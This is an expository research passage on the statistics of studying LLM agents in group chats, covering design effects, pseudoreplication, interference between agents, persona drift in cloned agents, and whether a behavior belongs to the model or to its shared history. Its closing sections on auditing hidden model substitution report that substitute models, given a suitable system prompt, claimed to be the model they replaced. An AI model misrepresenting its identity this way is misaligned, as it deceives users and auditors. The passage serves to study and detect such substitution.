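ρ is 0 if every server has the same share of ornate messages, and 1 if each server's messages are either all ornate or all plain. If half of all messages are ornate, even a ρ of 0.05 means that a typical server's share is about 11 percentage points above or below 50 percent.

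Suppose an observer averages k messages from one server, each with variance σ². If the messages were independent, the variance of the average would be σ²/k. But the variance of a sum also includes a term for every pair, and each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs adds ρσ². Dividing the total by k² gives

variance of the average = (σ²/k) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The factor 1 + (k − 1)ρ is called the design effect. Dividing the number of messages by it gives the effective number, which is the number of independent messages that would leave the same uncertainty. For 1,000 messages from one server with ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.05 = 50.95, so the effective number is about 20.

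| Source of the 1,000 messages | Design effect at ρ = 0.05 | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 server | 50.95 | 20 |
| 5 servers, 200 messages each | 10.95 | 91 |
| 50 servers, 20 messages each | 1.95 | 513 |
| 1,000 servers, 1 message each | 1 | 1,000 |

More messages from the same server hardly help, because the effective number of observations can't exceed 1/ρ. Increasing the number of messages from 1,000 to 10,000 raises it only from 19.6 to 20.0. Someone who can read only 1,000 messages learns far more from 20 messages on each of 50 servers than from 1,000 on one.

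In the urn, where every message copies a random earlier one, the correlation is much higher. Two new messages are both ornate with probability 1/3, compared with 1/4 if they were independent. Dividing the difference, 1/12, by the variance of a single message, 1/4, gives ρ = 1/3. For 1,000 messages, the design effect is then 334, so they are equivalent to about 3 independent messages.

The formula assumes that any two messages on a server are equally alike. In a real chat, messages from the same hour are probably more alike than messages a month apart, so a long log contains more independent observations than 1/ρ suggests, though possibly not many more. Suppose the urn again starts with one ornate and one plain message, but one time in ten the models follow their default, which is to be ornate half the time. Then 1,000 messages are equivalent to about 7.5 independent ones instead of 3, and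 a million are equivalent to only about 30.

The correction also depends on the question. Someone who only wants to know how ornate the bots on this server were last year can count the messages without any correction. The count needs correcting when it is used to estimate how such bots write on servers in general.

### One server can't reveal its own ρ

The numerator of ρ is the variance between servers, which an observer can't calculate from one server. Suppose 700 of 1,000 messages on an urn server are ornate. The usual formula gives 70 percent with a margin of error of 3 points, which is about right for this server but far too narrow for predicting the next one. From a single log, an observer can tell whether neighboring messages resemble each other more than distant ones, but not whether the whole server is more ornate than others.

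A hundred replies forked from the same point in a conversation are independent given the history, but they all share that history, so forking doesn't make them fully independent.

Even five servers give a poor estimate of ρ. Lin warns that with fewer than roughly 20 groups, a common correction for clustering can make results look more certain than they are. Lin also says researchers should treat results from fewer than five independent models as descriptive. Krishnamachari suggests at least 10 independent runs and considers 30 comfortable.

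Studies of simulated communities rarely meet that standard. In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) cite reviews that found nearly all such studies report a single run, which they compare to drawing conclusions from a single case study. They ran their own simulation of a technology forum 30 times, for 30 simulated days each, and compared it with 30 separate 30-day periods from a real forum on the site Voat. The simulated runs are independent of one another, but the real periods all come from one forum with a continuous history, so they are closer to 30 measurements of a single community.

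The right unit of analysis also depends on how widely a claim is meant to apply. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if they cooperate. They ran each condition 30 times and treated the run as the unit of analysis. Changing the layout of the persona description, but not its content, shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by as much as 76 percentage points, while the same change shifted another model's rate by 1 point. Thirty runs with one layout are therefore 30 observations if the claim is about that layout, but only one if it is about layouts in general.

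### When one bot's instructions reach another

The same shared history can also make an experiment understate an effect. Suppose an operator wants to know whether telling bots to cite sources makes them more accurate, and gives the instruction to six of the 12 bots in a channel, picked at random. The instructed bots get 80 percent of questions right and the others get 75 percent, while bots in channels where none has the instruction get 60 percent. The six uninstructed bots improved because they read the other six bots' messages, so the 5-point difference within the channel understates how much the instruction helps.

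When one unit's treatment affects another's outcome, statisticians call it interference. Hudgens and Halloran (2008), in *Toward Causal Inference With Interference*, use the example of infectious disease, where one person's risk of infection depends on who else has been vaccinated. They consider a population of groups, with interference possible within each group, and estimate average effects for groups in which different shares of the members are treated.

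The operator could do the same with servers, giving the instruction to no bots on some and to half the bots on others. If uninstructed bots get 75 percent right on the half-instructed servers and 60 percent on the rest, then reading instructed bots' messages raises accuracy by 15 points. Having the instruction as well adds another 5. A comparison within one channel would show only those 5 points of the 20-point benefit.

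Researchers can treat whole servers as units if nothing passes between them, a condition called partial interference. According to *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* (2013), those who assign treatments group by group can then analyze the groups as independent.

Groups on chat servers are often not independent because they share members. In Act I, members moved between channels, so the channels weren't separate units. Two servers can also be linked if a member of both carries over a joke, a favorite prompt or a bot's saved notes. *Estimating the total treatment effect in randomized experiments with unknown network structure* points out that the bias of standard estimates grows with the number of links between groups. One remedy is to merge linked servers into a single unit. If four of 12 servers share their regular members, merging those four leaves nine units.

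If one model runs on all 12 servers, an update to it would change them all at once. This wouldn't count as interference, since nothing passes from one server to another, but a comparison of behavior before and after the update would still rest on one event.

### Identical clones on a committee

In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) test how conversation affects agents that start out the same. Eight copies of Qwen3-122B form a committee. The copies share their weights, system prompt and sampling settings, and differ at most in a private brief, a document that presents the committee's task from one point of view. In a scenario called Greenfield, the committee divides a $10 million community grant among five purposes such as education and healthcare. In another, called Riverton, it divides $5 million that a company will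 spend on its transition to AI. One Riverton brief emphasizes efficiency and technology, and the other emphasizes employee training and support.

Before and after the discussion, each clone fills in the BFI-10, a personality questionnaire with ten items that it rates from 1 to 5. None of the items concerns budgets, so a change in the answers means that the discussion has affected more than the clone's opinion about the budget. The items yield scores for five traits, including extraversion and openness. A clone's drift is

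d = the sum over the five traits of |score after − score before|

which can range from 0 to 20. The drift of a run is the average over its eight clones.

The most informative comparison involves three conditions with the same briefs. In each, four clones have one brief and four have the other.

| Condition | Between the two questionnaires | Runs per scenario | Average drift, Greenfield | Average drift, Riverton |
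|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social (C2) | 30 rounds of conversation | 8 | 1.680 | 1.625 |
| Brief only (C4) | Nothing | 5 | 0.762 | 0.713 |
| Solo (C6) | 30 rounds of private writing | 5 | 1.450 | 1.425 |

In the social condition, clones talk only with others that have the same brief. Each round consists of four conversations between random pairs, with six turns each. The software extracts notes from these conversations and makes them available in later rounds.

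Conversation added 0.917 to the drift in Greenfield and 0.912 in Riverton. To test these differences, Zheng and colleagues considered all 1,287 ways of dividing the 13 runs into groups of eight and five. In Greenfield, only the actual division gives a difference that large, so p = 1/1,287, or 0.0008. In Riverton, p was 0.0039. The test avoids pseudoreplication because each run counts once.

The effect is consistent but small, at about 0.18 points per trait on the five-point scale. The idle clones also drifted, by more than 0.7, because the model samples its answers at random. When Zheng and colleagues gave the questionnaires again with the randomness turned off, the idle clones answered identically both times, while the clones that had talked still drifted by 1.227 and 1.094.

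The direction of the shift depended on the scenario. In Greenfield, extraversion and neuroticism rose relative to the brief-only clones in all eight runs. In Riverton, agreeableness fell in all eight runs and openness fell in seven. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that a model's persona depends on the subject of the conversation.

Results for other models vary widely. In a further test with the same numbers of runs, conversation added 1.645 and 1.289 to the drift of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but only 0.112 and 0.003 to that of GPT-4.1-mini. GLM-4.7-Flash answered the questionnaire almost at random, so its results can't show whether conversation affects its drift.

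It is also unclear what the questionnaire measures in a language model. Lin cites studies in which personality tests didn't recover their intended traits in models, and in which a model agreed that it was an introvert and also that it was an extrovert. Zheng and colleagues therefore describe their result as drift in a profile of responses. They measured it right after the conversations and didn't test how long the drift lasted.

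### Writing alone has much the same effect

Social clones differ from brief-only clones in two ways. They hear from a partner, and they spend 30 rounds writing about a budget, which could itself shift their personas. The solo condition tests the effect of writing without a partner. In every round, each clone reasons about the task in private, reconsiders, and writes down its current view of how to divide the money. The prompts forbid it to address or imagine another person. The social and solo conditions each require 720 pieces of writing per run.

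Solo writing raised the drift by 0.688 in Greenfield and 0.713 in Riverton, which is 75 and 78 percent of the shift in the social condition. A partner added the remaining 0.230 and 0.200, but neither amount is statistically significant (p = 0.143 and 0.392). The intervals run from −0.028 to 0.484 and from −0.100 to 0.514, so the data are compatible with a social contribution of zero or of half the total shift.

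Both estimates are positive, which makes some social effect plausible. But Zheng and colleagues matched the two conditions only on the number of requests, because they had no record of how much text the clones wrote in the social condition. If conversations were longer than private notes, length could explain part of the remainder. They also ran the solo condition only with Qwen3-122B, so nobody knows how much of the other models' drift requires a partner.

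The measured effect also depends on the baseline. Three runs per scenario had neither briefs nor conversation, and their clones drifted more than those with only briefs, by 0.425 in Greenfield and 0.267 in Riverton. Measured against these runs, the combined effect of briefs and conversation is 0.492 in Greenfield and 0.646 in Riverton. The greater drift without briefs may be chance, since each scenario had only three such runs, or a brief may steady a clone's answers.

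### Drift is not dependence

The paper's title claims that interaction breaks the clones' independence, which is a stronger claim than saying that conversation changes them. Zheng and colleagues conclude that each interacting population is one replicate. An average shift can't establish that independence is lost. Suppose every clone on every committee becomes one point more extraverted after talking for 30 rounds. The drift is large, but clones on the same committee are no more alike than clones on different ones, so ρ is 0. Now suppose the clones on half of the committees all become more extraverted, and those on the other half all become less extraverted. The average change is zero, and ρ is close to 1.

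Zheng and colleagues estimated ρ for their drift scores. They report no margins of error, so the table gives rough intervals calculated with the standard formula for groups of equal size.

| Scenario and condition | ρ | Rough 95 percent interval | Design effect | Clones | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenfield, social | −0.079 | −0.12 to 0.09 | 1.00 | 64 | 64 |
| Riverton, social | 0.034 | −0.07 to 0.36 | 1.24 | 64 | 52 |
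| Greenfield, brief only | 0.129 | −0.04 to 0.69 | 1.91 | 40 | 21 |
| Riverton, brief only | 0.043 | −0.08 to 0.57 | 1.30 | 40 | 31 |

According to the paper, treating agents as independent could overstate the sample size by a factor of up to 1.91, but that factor comes from clones that never talked to each other. Among the clones that did talk, the estimates of ρ are close to zero, and one is negative. On this evidence, the 64 clones that discussed Greenfield count as 64 independent observations of drift.

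Eight runs are too few to measure ρ well, as the intervals show, so this isn't evidence of independence either. At the upper end of the Riverton interval, the design effect would be 3.5, and the 64 clones would count as about 18 independent observations. The value of 0.129 for clones that had no contact is probably noise too.

Even a small ρ would matter on a busy server. With a ρ of 0.034, 1,000 messages would have a design effect of 35. An experiment with eight agents per run can easily miss a correlation that would ruin an analysis of a long chat log.

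Grouping the clones could also hide dependence, because each clone talked with only three of the other seven. If drift had a correlation of 0.2 within each group of four and none between groups, the estimated correlation for the whole run would be about 0.2 × 3/7 = 0.09. This lower estimate alone wouldn't change the design effect, which is 1.6 whether calculated within a group (1 + 3 × 0.2) or across the whole run (1 + 7 × 0.09).

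The opposing briefs are a more serious problem. If one brief leads to more drift than the other, the gap increases the variance within each run but not between runs, which lowers ρ. If the four clones with one brief all scored 1 and the four with the other all scored 3, every run would average 2 and ρ would be −1/7, the lowest value possible for eight clones. Comparing only groups with the same brief would remove this distortion. Zheng and colleagues have published every clone's scores, so anyone can do this.

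The drift scores also ignore direction. Clones that all become more extraverted get the same scores as clones that all become less extraverted by the same amount. If some committees moved one way and the rest moved the other, the scores would show no difference between runs.

A less prominent result in the paper is better evidence of dependence. In one condition, the clones had no briefs and talked in two separate groups of four, so the groups differed only in whom their members talked to. Every five rounds, the researchers privately asked the clones about their views and measured how much vocabulary their answers shared. In Greenfield, the overlap within groups exceeded the overlap between groups by 0.027 after five rounds and by 0.109 after 30, on a scale where 1 means identical vocabulary. In Riverton, the excess rose from 0.019 to 0.061. For clones that wrote alone, the excess stayed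 flat or fell. Zheng and colleagues calculated this afterwards and treat it as descriptive, but contagion should produce this pattern.

Some experiments described earlier show dependence more plainly. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents see how often others had recommended each song, groups running on the same model ended up with different hits. In Ashery and colleagues' naming game, 24 agents settled on one letter, so their final choices count as a single observation. The value of ρ therefore applies to a particular behavior, not to a whole chat. It can be close to 1 for a shared convention and close to 0 for how far questionnaire answers drift.

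### Counting agents instead of runs

Zheng and colleagues first treated each clone as one observation, and later each run. They report both analyses, so their paper shows how much the choice can matter. Each p-value in the table is for a difference in drift.

| Comparison | p, counting clones | p, counting runs |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation or not, same briefs, Greenfield | below 0.0000001 | 0.0008 |
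| Conversation or not, same briefs, Riverton | below 0.000001 | 0.0039 |
| Briefs and conversation against neither, Riverton | 0.002 | 0.0545 |
| Briefs alone against neither, Greenfield | 0.014 | 0.125 |

The effect of conversation is still statistically significant after the change. The last two comparisons no longer pass the usual threshold of 0.05, although the estimated differences are the same. This is partly because the test is of a different kind, and partly because only three runs had neither briefs nor conversation.

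If ρ is zero, as it may be, averaging each run's eight clones into one number makes the confidence interval only about 18 percent wider than necessary. A standard 95 percent interval extends 2.36 standard errors to each side with eight run averages, and would extend 2.00 with 64 independent clones. If ρ is 0.36, counting the clones separately makes the interval too narrow by a factor of 1.9. The recommendation to treat each conversation as one unit is therefore sound, even though the measured values of ρ don't demonstrate the need for it. Any reply in a group chat may depend on the replies before it, so researchers who treat replies as independent should justify that assumption.

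### Can one server be enough?

In *Is Pseudoreplication a Pseudoproblem?*, Schank disputes that pseudoreplication is a real problem. He argues that two concerns, that samples close in space or time may not be independent and that samples may not match the scope of the hypothesis, come from misunderstandings of hypothesis testing, randomization and statistical independence. Twenty years after his original paper, Hurlbert himself noted that there are valid ways to test for an effect in certain experiments without replicated treatments.

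The objection is partly right for group chats. The experiment with 12 bots takes place on a single server, but the software chooses at random which answers each bot reads, so the experiment can still provide good evidence that the bots influenced one another there. It can't show whether the influence would be as strong on a server with different members, a different topic or a longer history.

One server is also enough to show that a behavior is possible, such as four bots running on Claude 3 Opus describing themselves as one being. Estimating how common the behavior is takes many servers. If one server is picked at random and the behavior occurs there, the standard 95 percent interval for the share of servers where it would occur runs from 2.5 to 100 percent. If it occurs on five out of five, the lower limit is 48 percent, and with 20 out of 20 it is 83 percent. Act I wasn't picked at random,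 and its participants reported what struck them, so their report doesn't support even the 2.5 percent lower limit.

Not seeing a behavior is even weaker evidence. If 1,000 independent messages contain no example of it, its rate is probably below 0.3 percent. If the messages all come from one server and carry only as much information as 20 independent ones, that upper limit rises to roughly 14 percent.

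Ye and colleagues propose that more ambitious claims should require more evidence. A simulation that only suggests a hypothesis needs modest support, but researchers should still check that the result doesn't depend on one prompt, one run or one model. Causal claims need more support, and policy recommendations need the most. A striking evening on a chat server can suggest a hypothesis. The four Opus bots would count as four observations only if each had been in a separate channel that started empty and shared no notes or members with the others. Someone would also have had to choose the four channels before anything happened in them.

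## Is a behavior a property of the model or of the shared context?

Suppose someone runs Claude 3 Opus in four separate channels that start empty, and none of the bots describes itself as part of a collective. These are four independent observations, but they don't show that the reports from Act I were wrong about Opus. The behavior might appear only after a long conversation with other bots about what they are. If so, it could be specific to Opus, or it could be what any model would do in such a conversation.

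Saying that a behavior belongs to a model can mean at least three things, and each implies a different result when the model or the history changes.

### A character, a role or a disposition

The character view holds that training gives a model stable traits, which show in any conversation it joins. Classifiers can usually tell which model wrote a reply, at least when each model has written its whole conversation alone. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) identifies internal features for five personality traits and finds that steering a feature up or down shifts behavior in the matching direction across many situations, so a trait is more than a label for a few similar replies. But steering sets the level of a trait artificially, so the result doesn't show that an unsteered model keeps the same level from one conversation to the next.

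On the role view, the behavior belongs to the character that the context calls up. This is close to the role-play account of Shanahan and colleagues, and it explains how two bots on the same model can behave like different people. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, express a similar idea about human beings as a formula:

Y = f(τ, I, X) + ε

Y is what a person does, τ is the person's stable attributes, X is the situation, I is the identity that the situation brings out, and ε is noise. For example, the same person may be formal in a meeting and joke at dinner with friends. Harry and Feng write about people whom a language model simulates, but the terms also apply to the model itself if τ stands for what training has fixed and I for the persona that the history brings out. On the role view, observers of group chats repeatedly mistake that persona (I) for something training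 has fixed (τ).

If context causes a behavior, adding more context should be able to remove it. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B began to exceed a word limit as conflicting requests about style accumulated, then complied again as soon as a message restated the limit. The role view also predicts that another capable model, given the same history, would take on much the same character.

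On the disposition view, the model's property is the whole pattern of what it would write in each context. Dry salt is soluble because it would dissolve in water. Likewise, a model could be prone to mystical talk even if it never talks that way when discussing spreadsheets.

Psychologists reached a similar position about people. As *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) recounts, Mischel and Shoda argued in 1995 that behavior varies systematically with the situation. Fleeson proposed in 2001 that a trait is a distribution of momentary states. In his data, differences between people typically accounted for only 20 to 40 percent of the variance in how strongly they expressed a trait, and most of the rest was variation within each person. People still have personalities, so a model could have one too, even if context has a large effect on its behavior.

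Nothing can contradict the disposition view as stated, because the formula P_m(reply | s_m, h_t) is a mapping from contexts to replies that is consistent with every possible log. The view is informative only if the mapping is simple enough to predict what a model will do in a context nobody has tried. *Beyond Static Personas* (2026) offers some evidence that the mapping is orderly. Different questions on the same topic produced similar activity in a model's persona-related neurons, and the topics formed distinct clusters. The clusters may look tidier than they are, because the researchers plotted them with a method that looks for the directions that best separate labeled groups.

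### Two models on two servers

In an invented example, every bot on one server runs on model A and every bot on another runs on model B. An observer finds that 80 percent of replies on A's server are ornate, compared with 10 percent on B's. The table adds what each model would write if given the other server's history.

| | On A's history | On B's history |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 30% |
| Model B | 60% | 10% |

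Given the same history, whether A's or B's, A is only 20 points ahead of B. Moving either model from B's history to A's adds 50 points. So when each model has its own history, 20 points of the 70-point gap come from the model and 50 from the history. The observer sees only the 80 and the 10, and would probably conclude that A is far more ornate than B.

On the disposition view, each model has its own starting level, and a given history adds the same amount to that level for every model. This simple rule covers both the 20 points that the character view explains and the 50 points that the role view explains.

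Real models may not follow such a simple rule. Suppose B wrote ornately only 20 percent of the time on A's history, instead of 60. The gap between the models would then be 60 points on A's history and 20 on B's, so no single number would describe the model's effect. A would be much more ornate than B mainly on a server that is already ornate.

Part of behavior depends on the particular combination of person and situation, which statisticians call an interaction. Harry and Feng prove, under two assumptions, that simulated people with fixed profiles can't reproduce this part, however detailed the profiles are. A list of fixed traits for each model would miss it in the same way. It is uncertain how large this part is, since in one of their tests the signal specific to each person was near zero for every system.

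The model's share also depends on how it is measured. In the original table, the models account for 20 of the 70 points, or 29 percent. If the observer instead divides the variance of the four rates, as many studies do, the models account for 14 percent and the histories for 86, because variance squares the differences. A "percent of the variance" therefore can't be compared with a "percent of the way."

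### Filling the missing cells

Observation fills the two cells of the table where each model writes on its own server, and forks can fill the two where each writes in the other's context. The experimenter chooses a message on A's server and copies everything the software sent to A before A wrote it, including the system prompt and any stored notes. The experimenter then gives this copy to model B and saves the reply without posting it. The experimenter also gives the copy to A again, because A's original message was only one sample of what it could have written. Repeating this with messages from B's server completes the table.

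The experimenter should choose the messages by a rule, such as every 500th one, before reading them. Some replies are striking partly by chance, so if the experimenter chose replies for being striking, A's new replies would usually be less striking even if A had not changed.

If A's name appears beside its old messages, B will be writing under that name and may imitate what it has read about A. Neutral names avoid this, but A's messages are still labeled as B's own. Gemma stuck to an answer more firmly when the answer was visible under its own label, so part of the 50 points could come from this tendency. Attributing the old messages to another speaker would show how much.

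*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used forks to test how a model's earlier replies affect its final answer. The researchers took 2,973 conversations in which five models had received the details of a task bit by bit. They kept the users' messages, replaced all the earlier replies with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller sample, the gain was almost the same when the replacement text was as long as the original, so a shorter history doesn't explain the gain.

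They also changed one earlier reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly, and 57.6 percent of these changes did not affect the outcome. In 63.7 percent of the conversations, at least one change helped. That second figure probably overstates the effect of history, because each conversation had about six chances to improve and some might have succeeded on a rerun without any edit. Gains and losses may also cancel in the average. Still, the results are more favorable to the character view than Tian's style shifts after a handoff, at least for a model's ability to complete a task. They also show that an experimenter who forks a conversation only once may pick a point where the history hardly matters.

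Because the users' messages stay fixed, the forks leave out any influence that passes through the users.

### How many replies and how many histories

Suppose the experimenter uses H independent histories and generates n replies on each. The estimated rate of ornate replies then has the variance

σ²/H + w/(H × n)

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rate between histories and w is the average variance of single replies on one history. More replies per history reduce only the second term.

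If the rate averages 50 percent and σ is 20 points, w is 0.21. With 400 replies on a single history, the standard error is 20 points. It falls to 5 points if the same 400 replies are spread over 20 histories, and to 3 points if they are spread over 100. Twenty forks from one server don't count as 20 independent histories because their results are correlated, which is the problem the design effect accounts for.

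How often to regenerate depends on what a new history costs. For a fixed budget, the best number of replies per history is

n = √(w/σ² × cost of a history / cost of a reply)

If histories from separate servers are already saved and each costs no more than a reply, the best number is about 2. If each history costs 100 times as much as a reply because someone has to run a new server, the best number is about 23.

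Comparing two models on the same histories takes fewer histories than measuring one model, because a history that makes both models' writing more ornate by the same amount doesn't change the difference between them. This advantage is smaller when histories affect the two models differently.

### Inheriting another model's habits

Two studies of handoffs fill in tables of this kind with real models. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, had one model begin a series of related tasks, such as buying parts that must fit together, and another finish it. They place the second model on a scale between its own usual behavior and that of the first:

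shift = (behavior after the handoff − own usual behavior) / (first model's usual behavior − own usual behavior)

A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means that the second model behaves just like the first. In the invented table, B's rate rises from 10 to 60 percent when it takes over A's history. A's usual rate is 80 percent, so the shift is 50/70, or 0.71. The shift is also 0.71 when A takes over from B.

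The small model Qwen3.5-4B normally searched a shop with short queries. When it took over from the larger Qwen3.5-27B and inherited its history, it wrote more detailed queries, and its success rate rose by about 35 points. The larger model's own rate was nearly 50 points higher than the small model's. The larger model also changed after inheriting the small model's history, mentioning budgets and checking its work less often. Removing the reasoning from the history or summarizing it weakened these shifts.

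This favors the role view, because the habits came with the text. But a better model also leaves a more useful history. The pattern persisted when Choi and colleagues compared only runs with the same successes and failures before the handoff, but such histories can still differ in the information they contain for the next model. The researchers also report a correlation of 0.93 between how much stronger the first model was and how much the second one gained. Both quantities are calculated by subtracting the second model's usual score, so an error in that score would raise the correlation by itself.

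Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, tested every ordered pair of nine models. One model wrote all the replies except the last, and the other wrote the last. They compared the second model's score with its score when it had written the whole conversation itself. On a test of following accumulated instructions, GPT-5-nano's success rate was 13 percentage points higher when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the earlier replies, and Claude Haiku 4.5's was about 8 points lower when GPT-5-nano had written them. Of the 72 pairs of different models, 18 showed a statistically significant effect on that test and 16 on a test of reading comprehension, compared with about 4 expected by chance on each.

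They then fitted the effects with a simple formula:

effect of A's history on B = μ + α_A + β_B + remainder

where μ is an average, α_A measures how much A's histories help or harm whoever comes next, and β_B how much B gains or loses from other models' histories. This explained 70 percent of the variance in the effects on reading comprehension and 74 percent on instructions. It is the kind of compact rule that the disposition view needs, since two numbers per model predict most of what happens in 72 combinations.

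The percentages describe the effects of switching, not overall behavior, because subtracting the baseline removes each model's usual level. They may also be somewhat too high, because all eight effects for a given second model are calculated by subtracting the same baseline score. An error in that score would shift all eight effects and look like a trait of that model.

Khraishi and colleagues report that a model's influence on others (α) had a correlation of about 0.6 between the two tests, and its susceptibility (β) had a correlation of about 0.2. With nine models, the 95 percent intervals are roughly −0.1 to 0.9 and −0.5 to 0.8, so the data don't establish that the two correlations differ. If the point estimates are right, influence would be a fairly stable trait of a model, while susceptibility would depend on the task.

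### The model may have made the history

We can credit 50 of the 70 points to the history, but if A's bots wrote most of the messages on A's server, A is partly responsible for those points too.

The earlier formula for a settled channel, m = d/(1 − β), shows how far this can go. Here β is again the strength of contagion (not the β_B of the handoffs), and d is the ornate share without it. Suppose that the bots wrote everything, so that 80 percent of one history is ornate and 10 percent of the other. Reading a history with 70 points more ornate text raises either model's rate by 50 points, so β is 5/7. The models differ by 20 points on any given history, and the difference between their settled servers is

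0.20 / (1 − 5/7) = 0.70

The 20-point difference between the models is therefore enough to produce the whole 70-point gap, because each model keeps reading its own earlier replies, which strengthens its original tendency. On this reading, changing the model for one reply has an effect of 20 points, compared with 70 points for running a different model from the start.

Path dependence could also produce the same table, as in the urn, if an early member of A's server happened to love Victorian novels. Forks can't separate these possibilities because every fork starts from an existing history, but starting each model many times from the same beginning can. If A's servers keep becoming ornate, A is the cause, and if their styles vary widely, the first server became ornate largely by chance.

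### One world, ten times

Alisch and colleagues ran such an experiment in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, using fifty agents that all ran on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Each agent had a written persona and a private memory. The agents had no goal, and they could post publicly, send private messages or join group workspaces. The researchers started the same world ten times with identical personas and empty memories, so the worlds could diverge only through random sampling and the timing of the agents' turns.

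In every world, the agents first contacted many others and then kept up with only a few. The researchers called a pair lasting if its members stayed in contact for at least seven hours in a row. Of the 1,225 possible pairs among the 50 agents, 23 lasted in four or more worlds. Randomly reassigning partners while keeping each agent's number of lasting partners in each world would give an expected 12.2 such pairs. The excess is statistically significant, and differences in how sociable the agents were don't explain it alone.

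Most of the pairings were still due to chance. Of the 544 pairs that lasted in at least one world, just over two-thirds lasted in only one. Someone describing the friendships in a single world would mostly have described chance pairings.

The repeated pairs favor the role view, in a limited sense. Every agent ran on the same model and started with no history, so only the text of the personas could have favored the same pairs across worlds. But the same personas produced no such pattern on Llama 4 Scout, where no pair lasted in four or more of the ten worlds, compared with 1.9 pairs expected by chance. The effect therefore depends on an interaction between the personas and the model, which the disposition view explains best.

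A simpler measure also supports the character view. With the same personas, agents kept about 3 lasting partners each on Qwen, 2.6 on Llama, 23 on GLM-4.5-Air and 39 on Gemini 3.8 Flash. GLM and Gemini had only one world each, but an unusual world probably doesn't explain Gemini's result, because its agents formed about 975 lasting pairs, while the ten Llama worlds ranged from 31 to 97. However, reading someone's post counts as contact, so part of the difference may come from how much the models read rather than how sociable they are.

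Another result shows the danger of relying on one world. In the first Llama world, agents that expressed strong and similar emotions when they first met were 1.39 times as likely as the average pair to form a lasting tie. Across ten worlds, the ratio was 1.04, which is consistent with no effect.

### Exchanging memories and personas

Alisch and colleagues used saved copies of the agents to separate two parts of the context, persona and memories. They took the memories of the authoritarian agent mentioned earlier, which belonged to a separate world, and gave them to 20 ordinary agents that kept their own personas. They also gave the authoritarian persona the memories of 20 ordinary agents. Each combination completed 40 tasks, which yielded 105 measures of behavior. The table gives the average distance from the center of the ordinary agents, where 1 is the most extreme point the authoritarian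 agent reached.

| | Ordinary memory | Authoritarian memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary persona | 0.187 | 0.604 |
| Authoritarian persona | 0.567 | 0.898 |

The distance between an ordinary agent and the authoritarian one is 0.711. Swapping only the memory accounts for 0.417 of it, or 59 percent, and swapping only the persona accounts for 0.380, or 53 percent. The paper rounds both to about 60 percent. Memory had a slightly larger effect in 15 of the 20 pairs.

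Every agent ran on the same weights, so the experiment can't measure what belongs to the model. It supports the role view by showing how much behavior can change while the model stays the same. It also shows that the persona prompt is only part of the role. But an agent with an authoritarian persona wrote the memories, so they probably carry some of that persona.

All 20 pairs had the same authoritarian donor, and the tests used one world and one model. A donor with a milder persona, or one whose memories were almost all appointments, might give quite different percentages.

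The researchers also exchanged agents' memories and conversation histories inside a running world, leaving their personas in place. One agent, Leonard, had a lasting partner, Mary. After Leonard's memory and history were exchanged with those of another agent, Jacquelynn, Mary stopped writing to Leonard's account within a day. In a run without the exchange, she sent it 574 messages over the same period. She began writing to Jacquelynn's account instead, but sent it only 30 messages. Across four such exchanges, agents moved an average of 93 percent of the way toward the behavior of the agent whose history they received in choosing between private messages and public posts, but only 32 percent in choosing whom to contact. These averages are rough because the four exchanges involved only two pairs of agents.

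### A favorite digit that changes

A long conversation history can change a model's answers even when no other model has contributed to that history. Tian tested this with short questions of the kind auditors use to identify models. When asked for a random digit, Gemma-3-27B answers 3 in 94 percent of cases in a new conversation, but 7 in 77 percent of cases after a long conversation of its own. Claude Haiku 5.5 nearly always gives 37 when asked for a random integer after a long conversation.

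A favorite digit seems like a quirk that should belong to the model alone, so this counts against the character view. It also creates a practical problem. A test that compared these answers with answers from new conversations wrongly flagged Gemma as an impostor in all of its long conversations, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 28 percent.

The same questions identified substitutes every time, before and after a handoff, but that perfect score means little where the test also flags the honest model. When Tian set the thresholds using the honest model's answers after similar histories, the questions still caught 89 to 100 percent of substitutes. Each model's answers change with the history, but different models can still be told apart after the same kind of history. This is good evidence for the disposition view, since a property of the model persists, although it is visible only when the history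 is held constant.

A model's knowledge seems to drift less than its arbitrary choices. Tian also used questions about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, such as boiling points and the heights of mountains. With a threshold set from new conversations, a test using these questions flagged an honest Gemma in 25 percent of long conversations, compared with 100 percent for the test using arbitrary choices. The character view may therefore hold better for knowledge than for tics.

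Asking a model what it is doesn't reliably identify it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash called itself ChatGPT in 64 percent of new conversations, and with a suitable system prompt, every substitute model claimed to be the one it had replaced.

### A lineup on the same history

Tian's LINEUP test applies this lesson to ordinary replies. It uses a same-history reference, a sample of what the claimed model writes on exactly the history in question. The auditor sends that history to the official version of the model m times, scores all the replies for how much they resemble the claimed model's writing, and ranks the suspect reply among them:

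u = (references with a lower score + V × (references with the same score + 1)) / (m + 1)

V is a random number between 0 and 1 that spreads the result evenly within each rank. With four references and no ties, a suspect reply that scores lowest gets a u between 0 and 0.2.

If the suspect reply came from the claimed model, it is another draw from the same distribution as the others, so each of the five replies is equally likely to score lowest. This holds whatever the history contains and however much it has shifted the model's style, because all five replies follow the same history.

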